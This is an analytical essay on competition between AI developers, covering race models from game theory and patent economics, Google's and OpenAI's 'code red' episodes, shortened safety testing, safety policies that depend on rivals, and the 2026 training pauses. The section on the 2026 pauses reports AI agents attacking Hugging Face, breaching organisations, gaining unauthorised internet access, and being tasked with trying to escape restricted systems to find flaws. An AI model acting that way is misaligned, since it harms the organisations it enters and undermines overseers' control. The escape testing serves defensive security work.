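Disasters in the 2013 model are total and happen only at the end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models setbacks in which the careless developer loses everything it has gained but others are unharmed. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players in a population tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. The players race through many rounds, with a small benefit for each round and a large prize at the end. They can always follow safety rules, always ignore them, or start safely and then copy the opponent's last move.

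Careless developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones and suffer a setback with probability *p*. If the prize is large and close, everyone is better off being safe when:

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

This is because a field of careless developers reaches the prize *v* times as fast but keeps it only 1 − *p* of the time. Players actually become safe only when:

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

The 3 is the ratio of a careless player's winnings to a safe player's, each added up over the two kinds of opponent. A careless player wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it against a careless one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A safe player wins half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against a careless one, for a total of half a prize.

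If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, they are careless, and on average they gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks. Between the two, players choose carelessness even though they would all be better off with safety. Han and colleagues concluded that a regulator should intervene in this middle range, and that regulation below it could do harm. But they measured welfare by the developers' own average payoff. A regulator who also cared about people outside the race would want to intervene at much lower risks, since a developer's average gain doesn't make a 30% chance of a serious accident acceptable.

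Researchers have since used a similar game in experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models played the game, describes a race that lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. A player's chance of losing everything grows with the number of rounds they play unsafely, up to a maximum that differs between races. The table shows the average payoffs for players who are always safe or always unsafe, calculated from the formulas in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

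| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Both unsafe |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Both safe or both unsafe |
| 95% | 59 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | Both safe |

At a risk of 30%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both were safe. Above 51.5% it becomes a problem of trust, as at 60%, because each player does best by matching the other's choice. Above 92.1% only safety is stable. According to the experiment's title, falling behind drove players to develop unsafely.

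Whether a real race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the competitors stand to lose. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. This formula includes no loss from a disaster, so pausing can only make a country less secure, and both countries race. That conclusion is therefore mostly built into the formula.

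*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) includes that loss. A country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, and racing has a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 for a moratorium. If that means a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing, even a country that is certain to win the race can expect only 0.85. Two equal countries that both pause can each expect 1 − *W*/2, so pausing is better for both whenever *W* is below 0.3. This argument fails for countries that think the winner will take everything, because their *W* is close to 1.

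### Slowing down together

In the 2013 model, each team makes one choice and never sees what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at its own speed, *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

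The result depends on λ, the average rate of disaster while racing:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, because the extra growth is worth the danger even when both race.
- If λ is between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing (keeping level with safety) are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival won't.

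In one example, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets a payoff of 0.3396. Racing from the start gives it 0.3448. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though two level firms that paced together would get 0.40 each.

Greater danger encourages restraint here, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In that model, a catastrophe harms a country equally whether it or its rival builds AGI. The harm therefore cancels out when the country compares going first with going second, leaving only the fear of losing. The disagreement is about what restraint achieves. Greater danger is a reason to wait if waiting gives safety research time to catch up, but not if the rival will build the same dangerous system on the same day regardless.

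Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes pacing harder. The longer a firm can hide a new model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. The 2013 finding that information is dangerous concerned a single contest, in which a team can use information to judge how much safety to sacrifice to win. In a long contest, firms can also use it to catch anyone who breaks an agreement. A public ranking is therefore more useful if developers are trying to slow down together than if they are not.

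In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how a common limit might affect a race between three laboratories. The estimates cover the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories raced, this period would last 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If the laboratories still raced but each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

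The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the model until the laboratories chose to race at that speed, so it is not evidence that they would. The model is more useful for explaining why they race. Each wants the prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%. These figures are averages over the two orders in which the two motives can be removed from the model. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, so learning a rival's methods has a very different effect from learning only that the rival is close. One laboratory slowing down alone would achieve much less than all of them publishing.

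*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a limited pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides prefer it to a race. But racing may destroy the conditions for a deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make the United States and China more secretive and less able to cooperate on safety research.

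### Whether "race" is the right word

Some researchers think that describing AI development as a race is inaccurate and could start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University made the best-known version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of a real race, and of somebody winning it, from the dangers of race rhetoric, which could do harm even if nobody was racing. The rhetoric could make people see safety work and cooperation as obstacles to winning, and persuade governments to start competing. They preferred to describe AI as something countries could develop for their common benefit. Ó hÉigeartaigh was not against modelling races, and had helped Armstrong and colleagues with their model.

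The 2013 model illustrates how much rhetoric might matter. If talk of a race persuaded five teams that losing was twice as bad, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1, the risk in the no-information case would triple from 20% to 60%.

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, objected to the arms race comparison. In a simple arms race, a country that builds weapons is safer than one that doesn't, whatever its rival does. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but anyone who runs might break the ice under everybody. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the claim that racing is always in a country's interest, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race too. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a precaution one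 side considers reasonable can look like aggression to the other.

One reply is that the competition exists whether or not anyone calls it a race. In May 2015, two years before the race talk of 2017, Altman wrote privately that he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Another reply is that people disagree about the danger. Grace's comparison with crossing ice to reach riches shows that racing is foolish if the danger is high, but developers who race may think it is low. More careful developers then have to decide whether to let them get there first.

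Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that the critics are right at intermediate levels of danger. If the danger is low enough, firms race whether or not anyone calls it a race, and if it is high enough, constant racing is not stable. In between, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a firm that constantly hears that its rival will never slow down has good reason not to slow down either.

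## Has rivalry sped up development?

Rivalry has led AI companies to release products sooner and to spend much more on chips and researchers. It has probably also sped up the development of new capabilities, but nobody has measured by how much. The best-documented case is Google's response to ChatGPT, in which the company mainly rushed to release a kind of system it had already built.

### What patent races predict

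Economists have long studied a similar contest, the patent race, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to succeed gets the prize. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, gave each of *n* identical firms a constant chance of success, at a rate of *h* a year, however long it has already been trying. The firms' rates add up, so the average time until one of them succeeds is:

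expected wait = 1/(*nh*)

If *h* is 0.1, a single firm takes ten years on average, while four firms take 1/(4 × 0.1) = 2.5 years. Going from four firms to eight saves only another 15 months.

A firm can raise its own *h* by spending more. What it can expect to win, in today's money, is:

prize × *h*/(*a* + *h* + *r*)

Here *a* is the sum of its rivals' rates and *r* is the interest rate, which makes a distant prize worth less. Suppose the invention will be worth $10bn on the day someone makes it, both to the winner and to society, and that *r* and every firm's *h* are 0.1. With four firms, the invention is worth $10bn × 0.4/0.5 = $8bn today. A fifth firm brings the invention forward by six months on average, which raises its value today to $8.33bn. Society gains $0.33bn, but the fifth firm has a one-in-five chance of the prize and can expect $1.67bn. It would therefore pay up to $1.67bn to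 enter, although most of that expected gain would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

Loury concluded that each firm spends more than is socially useful, and that too many firms enter if research only becomes efficient above a certain scale. Both results assume that the winner collects the invention's full value to society. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the economics of innovation, Gilbert (2006) notes that research usually benefits society more than the firm that pays for it, which gives firms a reason to spend too little. AI also carries the shared dangers that Armstrong and others modelled, so getting it six months sooner could leave society worse off.

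Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, accepted most of Loury's conclusions but disagreed about how a firm responds to extra rivals. In Loury's model, firms pay the whole cost at the start, so each spends less when another rival makes that money less likely to earn a return. Lee and Wilde instead assumed that firms pay an entry fee and then a running cost until one of them wins. Another rival shortens the race, which reduces a firm's expected cost as well as its chance of winning, and each firm spends more because it has more reason to hurry.

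The table shows an example in which a firm's cost rises with the square of its success rate, the interest rate is 10%, and the prize is just large enough for a firm with no rivals to choose an *h* of 0.1.

| Assumption | Each firm's *h* with four firms | Expected wait with four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Effort does not change | 0.100 | 2.5 years |
| Loury: all costs paid at the start | 0.078 | 3.2 years |
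| Lee and Wilde: costs continue until someone wins | 0.132 | 1.9 years |

In all three cases the invention arrives much sooner than the ten years a single firm would need. AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they pay for data centres in advance but can stop paying for salaries and electricity. In the models, rivalry speeds up the first success under either kind of cost.

Some models of research races leave out the knowledge that a firm builds up along the way, as Doraszelski (2003) pointed out. When he included it, a firm that was behind sometimes spent more than the leader to catch up, while the leader relied on what it had already learned. In other models that Gilbert describes, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up and the leader no longer needs to hurry, so rivalry speeds up development only as long as the followers think they still have a chance.

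Evidence from other industries is mixed. Gilbert found some support for the view that competition encourages new products, but little for the view that monopoly does. Czarnitzki, Etro and Kraft used survey data from German manufacturers and found that the threat of new competitors led the average firm to spend a smaller share of its sales on research, but led established market leaders to spend a larger share. In 2022, Google was an established leader facing the threat of new competitors.

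### Google's "code red"

Google had a good reason not to launch a chatbot. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, and people who get a direct answer have less need to click on an ad. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, arguing that a monopolist gains less from innovating than a newcomer would because it loses the profits from its old product. According to later work that Gilbert summarises, this reluctance disappears when a rival is likely to make the old product obsolete anyway.

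Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers declared a "code red", according to the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, changed the work of many groups. The company moved staff from research and other departments to develop AI products before a conference expected in May.

Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA. At a staff meeting that December, an employee asked whether keeping it from the public had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. Less than two months later, on 6 February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* that selected testers could use Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and that the public would get it "in the coming weeks".

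The next day Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this "a new race" and said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bing had about 3% of the search market and Google about 93% (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). That week Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost more than $100bn in market value because of a factual error in a promotional video for Bard. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

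Executives' statements show how urgent the moment seemed to them. Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, emailed colleagues that the first company to launch a product wins in the long term and that "Sometimes the difference is measured in weeks", according to the New York Times article excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* Public remarks are less reliable evidence, because executives were also talking to customers and investors. Microsoft's Satya Nadella later attributed his own remarks to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). PYMNTS's *Google Says AI ‘Not a Race’ as Microsoft Launches Upgrades* reports that Google's Sundar Pichai complained that some people had tried to reduce the moment to "just a competitive AI race".

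### How much time did the alarm save?

Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later if OpenAI had not released one first. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes him as saying that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT appeared. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). If he was right, Google released Bard later than it had planned to release LaMDA. Pichai had an interest in suggesting that Google was never far behind, and Google had dismissed Lemoine, so neither is an ideal source. But their accounts agree that Google was going to release a public chatbot anyway, so competition would have sped up the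 release by months at most.

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind affected development more directly. ChatGPT had made it much harder to justify having the two laboratories duplicate each other's work. Even so, Gemini took until late 2025 to alarm OpenAI in turn.

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared his own "code red" and delayed OpenAI's advertising plans and other projects to concentrate on ChatGPT. He told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on it before the code red. As at Google three years earlier, the most visible effects were an earlier launch and a change of priorities. Any effect on research would have shown up in models that OpenAI had not yet trained.

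Competition from start-ups may have mattered more than competition between countries. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told the Washington Post in January 2023 that people had expected China to push American companies, but start-ups were doing it instead. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the technology behind ChatGPT was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had. He thought OpenAI's advantage came from releasing its models and learning from how people used them. If so, launching early could also speed up development, because the first company to launch would collect more feedback for its next model.

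### Bidding for researchers

By early 2023 several Google researchers had left to found their own companies, including Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and started Character.AI. Google hired him back in August 2024 through a deal reportedly worth $2.7bn, which was formally a licence to use Character.AI's technology. Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection AI that March, paying a reported $650m and hiring most of its staff, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

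Meta bid even more aggressively in 2025. It paid $14.3bn for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Altman claimed in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100m, a thousand times the raise OpenAI gave its founding team in 2015 to fend off DeepMind. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, that only a few senior people had received such offers, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. According to Goldman, dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left by December for Meta or for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

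These bids are clear evidence of rivalry but poor evidence of faster progress. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, the field gains no researchers, and a project at OpenAI may stall. But the researcher brings knowledge that helps Meta catch up, and over several years high pay attracts more people into the field. Meta's results suggest that money alone does not buy a lead, since it had no model near the top of Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026.

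### Spending and changes of leader

Spending on data centres and chips is different, because it adds computing power that did not exist before. Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725bn on capital investment in 2026, up 77% from $410bn in 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220bn, and Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205bn, about ten times its 2016 profit. These totals also cover warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so not all of the money is for AI.

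Executives have defended the spending in terms that fit Loury's analysis. Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. This reasoning depends on having rivals, because a company with no competitors could wait a year for cheaper chips without losing customers to a rival.

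Smaller companies raised money for similar reasons, as OpenAI did when it created its for-profit arm. According to the California Lawyers Association, Amit Mehta, the federal judge in the Google search antitrust case, found in September 2025 that the generative AI market was "highly competitive", with new entrants and access to billions of dollars of capital. Investors might have funded a single company with no competitors, but probably not on this scale or this fast.

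The lead also changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. The contest has evidently been close, and a close contest gives followers the most reason to keep spending. But frequent changes in the lead do not show that companies are developing models faster. If three equally good companies each released a better model every 21 weeks, at evenly spaced times, the lead would change every seven weeks without any of them speeding up.

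Epoch's index of model capabilities is a more direct measure of pace. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of useful work, and developers have a commercial reason to prepare their models for well-known tests.

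Some of the measured acceleration could also come from companies releasing models sooner after training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. If a company cut a seven-month delay like that to one month, its next model would appear six months earlier even if its research had not improved.

### What would have happened without rivals?

Even without rivalry, progress would have sped up somewhat, because chips have improved and developers now use AI to write code and run experiments. The first reasoning models appeared a few months after the date Epoch identified for the acceleration, which suggests that a new method also contributed.

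Rivalry may have contributed to some of these causes too. DeepSeek released a competitive reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI's first, and other companies soon followed. Nvidia could afford to develop better chips faster because AI companies were competing to buy them. Competition therefore deserves some of the credit for better chips and methods, but not all of it.

Competition can also slow research down. Loury's formula assumes that each firm has an independent chance of success. If four firms all try the same method, which works either for all of them or for none, they may take as long as one firm would. Leading laboratories mostly train similar models on similar data, so they are probably closer to this case than the formula suggests. Secrecy adds to the waste because laboratories repeat failed experiments that their rivals have hidden. OpenAI built GPT on research that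 Google had published, but a start-up today could learn much less from the leaders' papers.

Dividing computing power between companies could also slow development. If Sutskever was right in 2017 that progress depends on running the biggest experiments quickly, one laboratory with all the chips might advance faster than four laboratories with a quarter each. But without rivalry there might have been fewer chips in total, because much of the money for them came from companies trying to beat each other.

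A fair test would compare developers that had the same chips, methods and staff but faced different amounts of competition. No such group exists, because the leading companies have all faced much the same rivals. Their internal records would be the nearest substitute. Research plans and chip orders from before November 2022 would show what each company intended to do before ChatGPT, and the dates when it finished training each model would separate faster research from faster release. Researchers would also have to count the projects that companies set aside to hurry, such as those Altman delayed in December 2025. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 could provide another test if its competitors disclosed whether they changed their schedules in response.

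## Has rivalry made developers less careful?

Rivalry has probably made some developers less careful. The clearest case is OpenAI, where staff said they had only days to run safety tests before important launches. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also allow them to take fewer precautions if their competitors do. But competition does not decide everything, since both companies stopped or delayed training in 2026 even though this somewhat disadvantaged them.

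### What developers promised in 2017 and 2018

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California. It produced 23 principles for AI, each with the support of at least 90% of attendees. The fifth, listed as "Race Avoidance" in the institute's *AI Principles*, is that teams building AI should work together to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun signed the principles. Conn (2017) explained in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* that the institute thought the fifth principle necessary because the first team to make a breakthrough would get the money, prestige and market power. The signatories did not agree on specific safety standards or a way to check compliance.

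The Partnership on AI has lasted longer. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016 to study AI's effects and recommend good practice, and Apple and OpenAI joined in 2017. It cannot make a member delay a product. Greg Brockman of OpenAI suspected Hassabis of creating it to upstage OpenAI.

OpenAI made a much more specific promise in its Charter of April 2018. It worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

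The Charter defines AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but leaves most of the rest open:

- Who decides whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious? In practice it would be OpenAI, which would have billions of dollars riding on the answer.
- Whose estimate of the odds counts? Researchers' forecasts for AGI differ by decades.
- Does assisting a rival mean handing over staff, chips and unpublished research, or only advice on safety?
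- What happens to investors and customers? OpenAI had no investors when it wrote the Charter, and Microsoft put in $1bn the following year.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the promise as a safeguard, alongside the cap on investors' returns, in a structure meant to give the company good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, set out a new list without it. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But Altman did not say that he was withdrawing the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June. He promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but gave no reason for the omission. He does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further, but this would not require it to stop competing.

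Events have already come close to testing the promise. In September 2026 Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), a critical blog post. If he is right, any laboratory roughly level with OpenAI has better-than-even odds of reaching AGI within two years. By November Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to put more effort into safety, had the higher-scoring model. OpenAI has not announced that Anthropic or anyone else meets the condition. The promise may still formally exist, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it, because OpenAI could argue that it reached AGI first or that nobody has come close.

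### Whether openness makes races closer

OpenAI originally planned to reduce the danger of a race by sharing its work. Nick Bostrom questioned this plan in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (*Global Policy*, 2017). He treated openness as several separate choices, because a developer can share any one of its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals without sharing the others.

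Bostrom thought that most kinds of openness were good in the short term, since they spread useful technology and made it harder for a small group to keep the benefits. He worried about the period just before advanced AI. If the leader publishes its methods, followers catch up and the lead shrinks. To take hypothetical numbers, a leader whose lead shrank from nine months to three could no longer spend six months on extra safety work and still finish first. Open science and code could therefore make it impossible to win while using any safety method that causes delay. He favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, which did not have this drawback.

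The Charter seems to accept much of this. It predicts less publication of research over time, for reasons of safety and security, and more sharing of work on safety, policy and standards. The leading companies have since become far more secretive, but their leads still usually last only weeks, because researchers change jobs and developers can train models on each other's outputs. Secrecy has therefore not given the leaders the extra time that Bostrom's argument might suggest, and it has made it harder for outsiders to see how much safety work they do.

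### Less time for safety tests

OpenAI had a clear lead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, after about six months of testing. It spent much less time testing GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google, and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. The newspaper's sources said that further analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment rated the risk "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release.

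In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate new models, down from months. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. The sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One tester of GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a week-long test could miss something similar.

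OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, who ran its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can check more in a day than people can. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, so each differed less from one it had already examined. Neither point fully answers the complaint, because it came from testers who thought they needed more time.

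These accounts come from anonymous sources, and only the GPT-4o account links shorter testing to a particular rival's plans. The o3 tests took place during a close contest, three months after DeepSeek released R1, but a company with no close rivals would also have wanted to start selling o3 soon. Google held back LaMDA before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that a company under less pressure sometimes waits.

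### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

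The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less once a criminal can get the same help from another. This argument is fair for misuse but weaker for accidents, since a second developer losing control of a model adds to the danger whatever the first has done. Anthropic had already included a clause similar to OpenAI's in the October 2024 version of its own policy, and had promised to press the American government to regulate if it used the clause. Google DeepMind has also warned that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

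Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 version, it had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

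Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promising to stop alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's other reasons were that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the American government had turned against regulation, and that some of the strongest security measures were too hard for one company to achieve.

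The argument about careful developers holds only if Anthropic is substantially more careful than its rivals and stays that way when it is behind. Any other laboratory can make the same argument about itself. If they all do, none will pause, even if each would gladly have paused with the others. The old promise was also flawed, because breaking it under pressure would have damaged trust more than never making it. But it gave competitors more reason to expect restraint than the new policy does.

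### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. Both companies interrupted some of their work.

| Developer | When | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
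| Anthropic | August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI | October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November |
| Anthropic | November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

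OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the pause to look for weaknesses, partly by having teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI safety, reported in October that an earlier review had found several more vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

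Anthropic's six-week delay was different because no incident prompted it. Dario Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions) before training its next generation of models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

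Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research the next one, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with no human involvement.

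Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Amodei's claim that Anthropic delayed training for safety. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month when it published its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in time for its stock market listing. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with its competitors.

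Both companies have so far stayed at the top of the rankings despite their pauses. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking a stock index had to buy the shares that day. But a delay in the first stage of training affects models that would come out in 2027, so its full effect is not yet visible. Anthropic may have lost more through its earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

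### Trying to slow down together

Many people inside the companies wanted governments to make restraint less of a disadvantage. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety at Google DeepMind. Competitors can agree to create the option of slowing down much more easily than they can agree on a date for doing it.

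Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and repeated them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would then manage the pace together, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic took the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. On 29 September Donald Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors but cannot be enforced in court.

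By the end of November both leading companies were asking for further limits on AI. Amodei wanted laws that required risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and that limited AI self-improvement and the overall pace of development. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model even from use inside the company that built it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They wrote that OpenAI was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

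Eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki had proposed comparing laboratories by their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that GPT models are trained to reduce.

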